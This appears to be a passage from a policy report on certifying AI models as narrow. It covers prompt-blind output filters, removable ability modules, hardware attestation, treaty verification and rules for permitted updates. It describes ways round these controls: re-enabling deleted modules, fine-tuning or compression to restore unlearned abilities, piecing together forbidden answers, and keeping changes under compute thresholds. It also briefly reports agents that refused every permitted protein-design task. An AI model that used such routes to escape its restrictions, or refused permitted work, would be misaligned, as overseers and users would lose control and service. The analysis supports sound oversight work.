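
A domain certificate sets one limit, ε, for every answer in F. It covers all prompts, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

No one knows a useful limit of this kind for an ordinary language model, since some prompt might make a forbidden answer almost certain. Emde and colleagues therefore add a second model, the guide G, which they train only on text from the domain. The guide never sees the prompt. Their method, VALID, works as follows:

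1. The main model L proposes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system calculates L(y|x), the answer's probability given the prompt, and G(y), its probability under the guide.
3. If L(y|x) is no more than 2^(kN) times G(y), the system sends the answer to the user. The operator chooses k.
4. Otherwise the system discards the answer and tries again. After T failures it declines to reply.

The guarantee follows quickly. On any one try, the user receives y only if L proposes it, which happens with probability L(y|x), and only if that probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Over T tries, therefore,

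probability of receiving y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

For example, suppose L gives each token of a ten-token answer about tax a probability of 0.1, while a medical guide gives each 0.01. The ratio is 10 per token. With k = 2, the system accepts a ratio of at most 4 per token, so it rejects the answer. If T = 1, no prompt can raise the probability that the system returns that exact answer above 2^20 × 10^−20, or about 10^−14. If L also gives each token of a medical answer 0.1, but the guide gives each 0.05, the ratio is 2 per token and the system accepts the answer.

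Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the main model. They trained the guide, which had 184 million parameters, from scratch on about 200,000 pairs of questions and answers, and used non-medical pairs to represent F. When they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of good medical answers, 95% of forbidden answers had a limit below 10^−10. But a domain certificate has to cover the worst case, and bringing the limit below 10^−5 for every forbidden test answer meant rejecting 15% of good answers. On a medical benchmark, Llama alone scored 73.4%, while the certified system scored 66.7% with ε at 10^−5 and 47.7% with ε at 10^−10.

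These limits are weaker than they look because each covers only one exact wording. A user who wants advice on tax fraud will accept any of a million paraphrases, and a million answers bounded at 10^−5 each give a total bound of 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For the set F of all forbidden answers of length N, the bound is T × 2^(kN) × G(F), where G(F) is the chance that the guide alone would produce any of them. With k = 2 and answers of 20 tokens, 2^(kN) is about a trillion, so a useful bound would require the certifier to show that the guide produces a forbidden answer less than once in a trillion samples. Emde and colleagues regard the total as intractable, partly because nobody can describe F precisely, and instead report the worst answer in a finite test set.

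The guide does not see the prompt, which protects it from manipulation but also prevents it from checking which question an answer responds to. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that might answer "Once a year" to someone who asks how often to shower, because the same words are a good answer to a question about tax returns. A patient user could perhaps exploit this to collect forbidden knowledge through a long series of replies such as "yes" and "no". The guide also contains little medical knowledge, so it may pass an answer that sounds medical but is wrong.

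An engineer who has the main model's file can run it without the guide. The guarantee therefore applies to the service and gives no protection once the file has leaked.

### Serving a model with parts removed

VALID leaves the unwanted abilities in the weights and filters what comes out. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models in which some abilities sit mostly in removable parts. Their method is called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a transformer has a feedforward part, which GRAM treats as the core, and GRAM adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The combined output is

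h_out = E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + … + m_nE_n(h),

where h is the input, E₀ is the core, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

The training data is labeled by subject. When a batch is about virology, both the core and the virology module process it. Training always updates the module but updates the shared parts of the network only some of the time, so much of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the program sometimes switches on a random module, which trains the core to work with or without it.

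Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a subject's module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on data with the subject filtered out. GRAM produced five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed a separate run for each version.

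GRAM also handled missing labels better than filtering did. When half of the training data was unlabeled, a restricted GRAM model was as good at the removed subjects as an unrestricted model 60% of the way through its training. A filtered model was as good as an unrestricted model 85% of the way through. This difference matters because a certifier who relies on a developer's labels would have to expect gaps, but even the GRAM model kept a lot of ability in the removed subjects.

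As model size increased across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, restricted models fell further behind unrestricted ones on the removed subjects, but their general performance stayed close. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size. Roland and colleagues trained the models at the two largest sizes only once each, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was supposed to keep, a result they attribute to its training settings.

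The evidence on whether fine-tuning can recover the removed abilities is more limited. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the restricted models on 512 sequences from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning. But this was a small attack. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on that much text once takes about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP, or 30 seconds on an H100 at half its peak speed. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 305 million tokens, roughly 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues also used the same number of sequences for larger models trained on more data, so those models faced a relatively weaker attack. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability.

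Someone who has the full file can restore an ability by turning its module's output back up from zero to full strength. A developer can prevent this by deleting the modules before sharing the file, as Roland and colleagues suggest for open releases. The stripped file would have its own hash and could have its own weights certificate. Four modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations, so a system certificate for a service that keeps the full file would have to specify which modules are on and who can switch them.

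The design removes a few listed subjects from a general model, whereas a narrow model should lack everything except its own subject. Reversing the design would require a core that knows only radiology and a removable module for everything else. But radiology answers depend on ordinary language, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap this much.

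### Checking which file is running

An inspector who sends questions to the hospital's server can't tell from the replies which file it has loaded. Confidential computing can help by running the software inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose memory the machine's owner can't read. When the software starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the inspector can trace to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. The inspector then only needs to compare the signed hash with the certified one.

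In April, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) judged confidential computing practical only for smaller models, because most such systems ran on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. In June, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported measurements on a machine with eight linked Nvidia B200 chips, including tests of a model with 397 billion parameters. Encryption slowed well-configured systems by about 1% to 3% when answering requests and by 10% to 13% in training. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not test whether the protection holds. Their results also cover a single machine, while the largest training runs use thousands of chips.

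Attestation can also cover a file's history. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that signs records of fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. A fine-tuning record ties the original file and the training data to the resulting file. An evaluation record ties a score to one exact file, which would make it harder for an operator to test one model and serve another. The overhead was under 11% for common operations.

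A signed hash establishes which file is running on one machine. The certifier needs separate evidence that the file is narrow, and the signature doesn't rule out a second copy on another machine.

The hardware's protection also depends on where the machine is. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes practical attacks, disclosed in 2025, by people with physical access to the machine, and notes that guarded data centres are much safer from them. Attestation is therefore better evidence about a hospital's model running in a cloud company's guarded data centre than about a model running on its owner's premises.

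*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists several companies that already sell confidential inference as a regular service. None of the four large services that Ansari examined in May 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) offered it through its ordinary interface. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology.

### Narrow models inside general systems

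A protein model keeps the same weights, and therefore the same certificate, when a general agent starts to use it. An agent is a language model that plans a task, operates software and acts on the results. Together, the agent and the protein model are a general system that can read the literature, write code and design proteins. The protein model's certificate is still true, but a regulator can learn almost nothing about the combined system from it.

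*Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) describes a language model that operates Rosetta, a leading program for designing proteins. On standard designs, the two together matched specialised models and expert baselines. Rosetta is physics-based software, so a regulator who examined only trained weights would find nothing in it to certify. The software connecting the language model to Rosetta also mattered, because prompting alone often failed to produce usable commands.

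Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 general models as agents operating protein-design models such as AlphaFold 3 in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. Seven refused every task. The others differed widely in performance, and even capable ones planned inconsistently. Swapping one agent for another can therefore greatly change what the combined system can do, even when the protein model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns that agents and biological tools together may create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone.

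A certifier could make the certificate more informative by measuring what the narrow protein model adds to the agent. For each task, the certifier would compare the agent's performance with and without the protein model. On most tasks outside biology, the difference should be close to zero. That would reassure a regulator concerned only with superintelligence, because the agent needs its own authorisation anyway. It would be less reassuring under a law like Sanders and Casar's, which lists particular dangerous abilities, because the protein model might improve one of them. The certifier would also have to repeat the comparison when better agents appear.

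A regulator would have a harder problem if no single part of the system were general. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general AI might first appear as a network of more limited agents that pass tasks to one another. In their example, one agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third analyses them with code. A coordinator then writes a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The idea builds on Drexler's 2019 model of superintelligence as a collection of specialised services. In principle, every part of such a network could be correctly certified as narrow even if the network as a whole were general.

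The example doesn't quite show that narrow parts can add up to a general system, because the coordinator may already be fairly general. It has to understand the request, divide up the work and write the report. Tomašev and colleagues think a network might manage without a coordinator, but they are describing a possible future rather than existing systems.

One proposed test is to look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone. A certifier could run this test on a closed hospital service because its tool list names every part, but no such list exists for agents that meet on the open internet.

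A system certificate could also forbid general agents from using the service, but the operator would struggle to enforce the ban. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards built into biological tools were ineffective against current agents. Identity checks can establish who is responsible for an account, but not whether a person or a program wrote each request.

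### The case for certifying the system

The case for certifying systems starts from the fact that people can use a model's abilities only through some system. Someone who can get only X-ray findings from a general model on a guarded server cannot use its other abilities. If controls limit the possible changes to a set that a certifier can examine, outsiders can verify those controls, and the controls stay in place, the certifier does not have to predict what unlimited access to the weights would allow. Hospitals could then use the best available models, most of which are general.

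People need a system to use an ability, and a thief's own computer is one. Once someone steals or publishes the file, the operator's controls don't apply to the copy, and whoever has it can make any change in M. Ansari points out that a model running on a private machine has no shared monitoring. Nobody can recall the copies either, so withdrawing the certificate would achieve little.

The risk of a leak rises steeply with the number of copies. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 hospitals each hold an unencrypted copy of the radiology assistant, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking in any year. The chance of at least one leak within five years is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. With a single central copy at the same yearly risk, it is about 5%. A certifier should therefore be much more willing to approve one hosted service than a hundred local installations of the same model.

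Whether controls reduce the possible changes enough depends on who is trying to bypass them. Ansari rated the same 20 controls, including usage records, output filters and off-switches, against different opponents. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use.

| Opponent | Controls rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
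| User with the resources of a state | 3 |
| Operator with the resources of a state | 0 |

The ratings are judgements rather than test results. The zero is there because nearly every control relies on the operator's cooperation, and a state can run the model on its own machines, where no platform enforces the rules. Three controls, including attestation, still offer partial protection.

This weakness is serious for a treaty, because the operator may be the very party that the treaty is meant to restrain. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would not trust each other. Under their agreement, monitors would begin by finding out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Other researchers have worked on how a distrustful inspector could check this:

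- The operator declares each job as training or inference and states where in memory the weights are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how security features in the chips could back up such declarations.
- A device at the edge of the data centre records all traffic in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one.
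- The inspector runs a sample of the declared jobs again and compares the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates that the outputs can match bit for bit if the inspector knows the relevant settings. An operator then can't dismiss a mismatch as random noise.

Spot checks could be quite effective at catching an operator who substitutes a different model. If the inspector re-runs one reply in a thousand, chosen at random, an operator who used a different model for 3,000 replies has a 5% chance of escaping detection. But the inspector needs somewhere to re-run the replies without exposing the operator's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order" and judges verification difficult overall.

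The same paper describes compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that its declared jobs leave too few chip-hours for a forbidden training run. This works much better for large runs than for conversions that need little compute. A site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. At half the chips' peak speed, training at 10^24 FLOP would use nearly 8% of them, but a conversion at 10^20 FLOP would use less than one part in 100,000. Accounts accurate enough to enforce MIRI's Strict Threshold could therefore miss someone turning a narrow model into a general one, if the conversion needs that little compute.

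The controls also have to stay in place between inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates site visits as usable today but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Attestation could fill some of the gaps if the inspector demands a fresh signature at short intervals, but the survey concludes that more research is needed before attestation can withstand a state with physical access to the machines. For now, a system certificate is most credible when a private operator runs the model in someone else's guarded data centre under a government that can punish violations.

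Supporters of weights certificates can reply that evidence about the weights matters most when the weights are least secure. A certifier can rely mainly on access controls while the weights stay on one guarded server, but once they are public, the only thing left to certify is what someone could turn them into.

| Test case | Likely custody | What the certificate would mainly rest on |
|---|---|---|
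| Protein model | Often public | The cost of converting the weights |
| Driving model | A copy in every car | The cost of converting the weights, with encryption as a delay |
| Radiology assistant | One guarded server, if the operator chooses | Access controls and attestation |
| Untrained random network | None, since anyone can generate one | Nothing about the file; controls on training |

The reply is sound, but it requires the strongest weight-level evidence, and recovery experiments can't prove that conversion takes substantial resources. A cautious certifier would have to refuse certification when custody of the weights is weak and the resources needed for conversion are unknown. The radiology assistant could be certified as a hosted service, but not if its developer published the weights. The driving model is harder to certify if it runs on a computer inside each car, because every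 owner then has physical access to a copy and nobody has measured the resources needed to convert it.

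## Permitted modifications and when a certificate lapses

The hospital will need to update its radiology assistant while the certificate is in force, because new scanners produce slightly different images, doctors report mistakes, and programmers fix security holes. A useful certificate therefore has to list the permitted modifications, meaning those the operator can make without a new examination. A certificate for only one exact configuration would end with the first security patch. Covering every later change would soon make it meaningless, because the operator could turn the assistant into a different service.

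This list covers the changes an operator may make to the model and still keep the certificate, whereas the modification budget covers changes a thief or a careless customer might make. The radiology assistant would fail at almost any budget, so its certificate depends on the list and on the operator's willingness to follow it.

### What each kind of change can add

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sorts changes by whether they affect the model, the system around it, its safeguards or the organisation that runs it. (The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.) A certifier also needs to know how much ability a change can add. This depends little on which part is changed. For example, giving a model a new tool changes none of its weights but may add more ability than months of fine-tuning.

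| Change | Approval in advance | Evidence for each use |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Yes, for a named program | Tests for suppressed abilities, repeated on the smaller file |
| New instructions from the operator | Yes, if the service is narrow whatever the prompt | None in that case; otherwise the full set of tests |
| New tool | Only for fixed tools with a limited function | Tests with and without the tool, and with the other tools switched on |
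| Small adapter | Yes, for a fixed training recipe and data source | Tests of the adapted model, including a standard attempt to retrain it |
| Continued pretraining | Rarely | A new examination |
| Merging with another model | No | A new examination, with the history of both models |

Compression makes a model smaller, for instance by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. A compression program that reads only the weights can't add knowledge that they lack, but it can bring back an ability that developers have suppressed through unlearning. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so compression erases the change. If this happens to enough weights, the ability may return.

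New operator instructions are harmless if the certifier has established that no prompt can bring out a forbidden ability, since those instructions are part of the prompt. But many services stay on their subject only because of hidden instructions. Those instructions are a safeguard, so an operator who rewrites them should have to repeat the tests.

Tools are hard to approve one at a time because they can work together. In a radiology service, a file reader and a code runner may each be harmless alone, but together they let the model run any code a user uploads. Ten optional tools form 1,023 possible combinations, so a certifier would probably approve a few fixed sets. Adding a tool that calls a general model should always require a new examination.

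Adapters can also interact, so approval of each one separately does not cover using them together. For example, suppose a certificate limits the output of the network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x to at most 3 at x = 1, and both weights equal 1. One adapter doubles w₁ and another doubles w₂. Either adapter alone gives an output of 2, which is allowed, but the two together give 4, which is not.

Continued pretraining uses the same process that gave the model its abilities, so a certifier can't assume its effects will be small. A short run on more radiology reports might qualify for advance approval, but a long run on general text should not.

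Merging can be as simple as averaging the weights of two models with the same architecture. For models with seven billion parameters, that takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP, which is about 500 billion times less than the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require reports. But the model being merged in may have taken 10^24 FLOP to train, and the merged model could inherit some of its abilities. A rule that counted only the FLOP used in the merge would leave out nearly all the computation that went into the result.

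### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators of other complicated products have had to decide which changes to allow. Four existing rules differ in what they cover and in what triggers a new examination.

| Rule | Object | Allowed without a new examination | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device plan | A device, including its AI software | Changes described in the approved plan | A significant change outside the plan |
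| US aircraft type certificate | A design | Minor changes, by an accepted method | A major change; a very extensive one requires a new certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system with an intended purpose | Changes foreseen in the first assessment | A "substantial modification" |
| EU guideline on general-purpose models | A model | Most fine-tuning | More than a third of the original training compute, which creates duties but no examination |

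The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the closest precedent for approving AI updates in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without filing a new application. The FDA published its first final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025.

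FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA guidance covers the three main routes to market, from the one for devices that resemble one already on sale to the one for devices that need the strictest review. It also uses a flowchart and example scenarios to show when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

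A plan for the radiology assistant might allow retraining every three months on up to 20,000 new reports from the same hospitals. It would specify a fixed set of test scans, the lowest acceptable accuracy and the person who can stop a release. The manufacturer has to commit to the test before seeing the result, so it can't switch to an easier test when an update fails.

The FDA's criterion is whether the device remains safe and effective, not whether it remains narrow. An update that improved the radiology assistant's reading of X-rays but also restored its knowledge of chemistry would pass a plan that tested only X-ray reading. A certifier could use the FDA's procedure but would have to add tests for abilities outside radiology, including a standard attempt to recover them by fine-tuning.

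### Type certificates for aircraft

Aviation authorities certify designs separately from individual aircraft. Under Part 21 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations, a type certificate covers a design and its operating limits. Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while maintenance and any alterations follow the rules. An AI regulator could similarly issue one certificate for a weights file and another for each hospital's installation.

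Part 21 calls a change minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A manufacturer that makes a major change can have its type certificate amended. Another company making one, such as a firm that fits cargo doors to passenger jets, needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the alteration and its effect on the original design. If a proposed change is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation of the aircraft, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

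A supplemental certificate would suit adapters. The adapter's developer would have to show that a particular base model stays narrow with the adapter attached, but would not have to repeat the whole examination of the base model. Under US supplemental certificates, the installer must usually also check that the alteration is compatible with earlier ones. A hospital that combined two approved adapters would need to make the same check.

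The comparison with aircraft is weaker on measurement. Engineers can calculate how a cargo door changes an aircraft's weight and strength, and they know a good deal about which parts it affects, but nobody can calculate from an adapter's size how it will change a language model's abilities. A certifier would therefore have to treat many more model changes as major, at least until researchers had tested a large number of them.

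### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which include AI in many regulated products and in sensitive uses such as recruitment. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if it stays with its current user. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if it is made after the system goes on the market or into service, was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment, and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose.

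The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but kept the 2024 wording of both the definition and the rule on new assessments, as the marked-up version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July and delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for the products in Annex I.

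The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Machinery law defines substantial modification similarly, according to Schnurr, so the basic approach to changes should remain much the same.

For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider "pre-determined" and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This rule resembles the FDA's plan, and it gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically, because the scope of the first assessment determines who has to do more work later. A narrowness certifier should refuse entries such as "retraining to improve performance", which would cover almost anything.

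Schnurr's example of a retailer's recruitment software shows how hard it is to draw the line. The software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Using it to judge existing employees for promotion, with new company data and analysis of video recordings, is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining it on the last 12 months of applications, or lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist, would be one. The supplier might also replace the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer version. The retailer's purpose would stay the same, but this would be the most serious change for a narrowness certificate.

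The definition depends on intended purpose and compliance, so it can miss a growth in ability. If an update restored the radiology assistant's general knowledge but the hospital kept using it for X-rays, its intended purpose would not have changed. A new assessment would then be needed only if the update affected one of the high-risk requirements, such as accuracy or robustness, and none of these requirements limits how much a system can do outside its purpose.

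### The one-third guideline

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it must document what it changed and the new training data. This guideline is not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

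The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the one-third compute figure as an indication of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and notes that other evidence could also establish this. But the Commission's FAQ states the test simply as one-third of the compute, and most companies will probably apply it that way.

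A company may not know how much compute went into the original model. For this case, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines provide substitute thresholds of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

A relative limit permits larger modifications to larger models. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification of just under 10^25 FLOP would fall below the limit, yet use nearly ten times as much compute as MIRI's Strict Threshold allows for an entire model. The limit is also far too high to detect the recovery of a withheld ability. Restoring the ability in the largest filtered protein model took at most 0.4% of its pretraining compute, about 80 times less than the one-third limit. That model is too specialised for the EU rule to apply, but the comparison suggests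 the rule would reveal little about a general model with something filtered out.

The Commission designed the rule to decide who must write the documentation, and it wanted to spare most companies that fine-tune models from that duty. The rule would be a poor test of whether a model is still narrow.

### The draft treaty's limit on post-training

The treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It* prohibits any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole.

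Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP beforehand. For these runs, the treaty's agency would approve in advance a set of small modifications that developers could make to the training procedure during the run, which might include lowering the learning rate halfway through. Developers would have to report each modification when they made it. The article contains no similar list for a finished model, so what its owner may do later depends mainly on compute.

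The protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues offers a way to test these limits. Restoring the withheld ability in their largest model took at most 24 exaFLOPs, or 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The comparisons are

10^23 ÷ (2.4 × 10^19) ≈ 4,200 and 10^22 ÷ (2.4 × 10^19) ≈ 420.

The recovery therefore used about 1/4,000 of the compute allowed by the ceiling on post-training and about 1/400 of the reporting line. One H100 at half its peak speed could run for more than seven months before reaching that line. If a certificate's only condition were that nobody exceed the treaty's limits, someone could restore the ability without violating that condition or having to report the work.

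This gap concerns withheld abilities. It doesn't show that general ability would take as little compute to add, because the protein model had already learned most of its field and needed only one missing part. Nobody has measured how much compute it takes to turn a driving model into a general assistant. If it takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the ceiling would prohibit it. At 5 × 10^22, the developer would have to report it, and at 5 × 10^21, the treaty's agency might never hear of it.

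The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and restoring a model's knowledge of viral proteins is a long way from that. Lowering the reporting threshold by a factor of 400 would also bring in a huge amount of ordinary research. The treaty's limits therefore cannot also serve as the conditions for a certificate that a model lacks some particular ability.

### Compute, data or retested ability

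Compute is an attractive measure because an operator can log it and an inspector can check the log. It works best for continued pretraining, where a large effect usually takes a lot of computation. It works badly for merging and for direct edits to the weights. In one small transformer, direct edits to only 257 numbers added a new skill.

Even for ordinary fine-tuning, one compute figure can't describe a whole model. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter model, performance on some groups of viruses recovered within 0.6 exaFLOPs, while another group took more than 4. A certificate with a compute limit would have to base that limit on the ability that is easiest to restore, and the certifier may not know which one that is.

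A rule about data could limit its amount, source and subject. It might let a hospital train on its own X-ray reports but not on text from the web. The training data is more informative than the amount of compute, because restoring a model's knowledge of chemistry usually requires some chemistry data. But permitted data can have wider effects, as when fine-tuning on non-viral proteins improved a filtered model's predictions about viral ones. An inspector would also need access to confidential records to check that the X-ray reports contain nothing else.

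Retesting measures ability directly. After each change, the operator would rerun the original tests and then try to fine-tune the new version for a few forbidden tasks. The second step is essential because two models that give identical answers can respond very differently to training. It may also be affordable, since a recovery attempt like the most expensive one by Maiwald and colleagues costs at most about 80 dollars, and ten attempts per release would cost at most about 800 dollars.

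One success would be a good reason to end the certificate, but ten failures would be much weaker evidence for keeping it. The safest rule combines the three measures, so that the certificate lapses if the operator exceeds the compute limit, uses data from outside the approved sources, or fails a test. Merging the model with another or giving it new general-purpose tools would require a new examination regardless of these measures.

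### Many small changes

An operator can keep each update within the permitted limit and still end up with a very different model. Suppose a certificate allows a score of up to 0.30 on tasks outside radiology, the model starts at 0.25, and each monthly update may raise the score by 0.01. If the certifier only compares each version with the last one, the score could reach 0.37 after a year. The certifier can solve this by checking every version against the original 0.30 limit, provided that the test questions stay the same and don't leak into the training data.

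Compute limits need a running total too. Ten modifications that each use 10% of the original training compute add up to 100%, though each is well below the EU's one-third threshold. Orrick notes that the Commission's guidelines do not specify whether modifications over time count together, and advises companies to track them in case they do. The treaty's limits apply to "any training run", and its article on training has no rule for adding runs together. A developer could do a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, almost 10^24 in total, without reporting any of them, unless the agency decided that they were a single run.

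The definition of narrowness suggests how to keep the account. If a model is narrow for every change costing up to B, and an operator makes a change costing c, then the new model is narrow for every further change costing up to B − c. Anything more expensive might take the total above B, where the certificate promises nothing. (This assumes that costs add up and that the certificate covers one change followed by another.)

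With a budget of 10^20 FLOP and updates of 5 × 10^18 each, the guarantee would run out after 20 updates, even if the model never failed a test. A new examination could restore it. Exhausting the budget is a clear reason for a certificate to lapse, but only if the certifier had good grounds for the budget B. No one can yet prove such a budget for a large trained model, so in practice keeping a running total of the compute spent on updates would be a precaution.

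Later changes to a model can also remove the evidence of earlier ones. After Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered model's missing ability, they fine-tuned both it and a never-filtered model on laboratory measurements. The two models' correlations on held-out viral measurements then differed by at most 0.001. A tester who received only the later version would have little chance of discovering that it had been filtered. The certificate should therefore require a signed record of every version since the original.

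Schnurr suggests that the EU could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' costs. US aviation rules similarly require the Federal Aviation Administration to consider a change together with earlier relevant ones when it decides whether the change is significant enough for newer safety standards to apply.

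That did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX disasters. The agency approved the aircraft in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from the 1960s. During development, Boeing had greatly increased the power of an automatic system that pushes the nose down, and had extended it to low speeds. The system played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft. AI certifiers should expect the same problem when developers keep adding adapters and tools to a familiar base model.

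A change to one model can also affect a system that uses its outputs. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers, including one that estimates the risk of surgery and one that monitors patients for deterioration afterwards. The first system's supplier updates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system uses the first's scores to set alarm thresholds, so it may now work less well even though it hasn't changed. A certificate for a service with several models should therefore list the other systems whose outputs the service uses, and require new tests when one of them changes.

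### Expiry and withdrawal

Certificates also need an expiry date, since someone may discover an easier way to convert a model that hasn't changed. Under the AI Act, certificates from independent assessment bodies last at most five years for systems in regulated products and four years for the uses in Annex III. The body can renew a certificate after a reassessment. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem in time.

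Four or five years seems far too long for a certificate based on failed attempts to retrain a model, given how fast retraining methods improve. One year would be more reasonable, with an earlier review if researchers publish a better attack.

One discovery may affect many certificates. Aviation authorities deal with this by ordering the owners of every aircraft of a given type to correct a fault. The draft treaty would let its agency pause a whole class of training runs after finding worrying abilities. A certifier could suspend every certificate that relies on an unlearning method that has been defeated, and operators of hosted services could switch to another model.

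### The burden of proof

The operator usually knows the most about whether a change is on the permitted list, but it also has the most to lose from a new examination. Under the AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no independent body, for most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment. An operator that classified its own update as routine might therefore be the only party to have reviewed it.

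Responsibility becomes less clear when a different company makes the change. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider, and the original provider must cooperate. But Schnurr finds no direct duty to tell the original provider about the modification. For general-purpose models below the one-third threshold, Orrick thinks responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, who may not know about the change. The firm recommends contracts that require customers to report modifications and allow audits. A narrowness certificate could require such reporting to remain valid.

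Under the draft treaty, a planned run counts as approved if the treaty's agency doesn't respond to the report of it within 30 days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, and the parties can appeal against excessive delays. This protects developers from an agency that ignores them, but an overworked agency could approve a dangerous run by missing a deadline.

Whether a change should be allowed by default depends on whether it can be reversed. If a hosted service gains a forbidden ability, the operator can restore the previous version within minutes, so it seems reasonable to allow listed changes immediately and inspect a sample of them later. Published weights can't be recalled, so an operator should first have to show that new weights still meet the certificate's terms, and if the certifier doesn't reply, that should count as a refusal.
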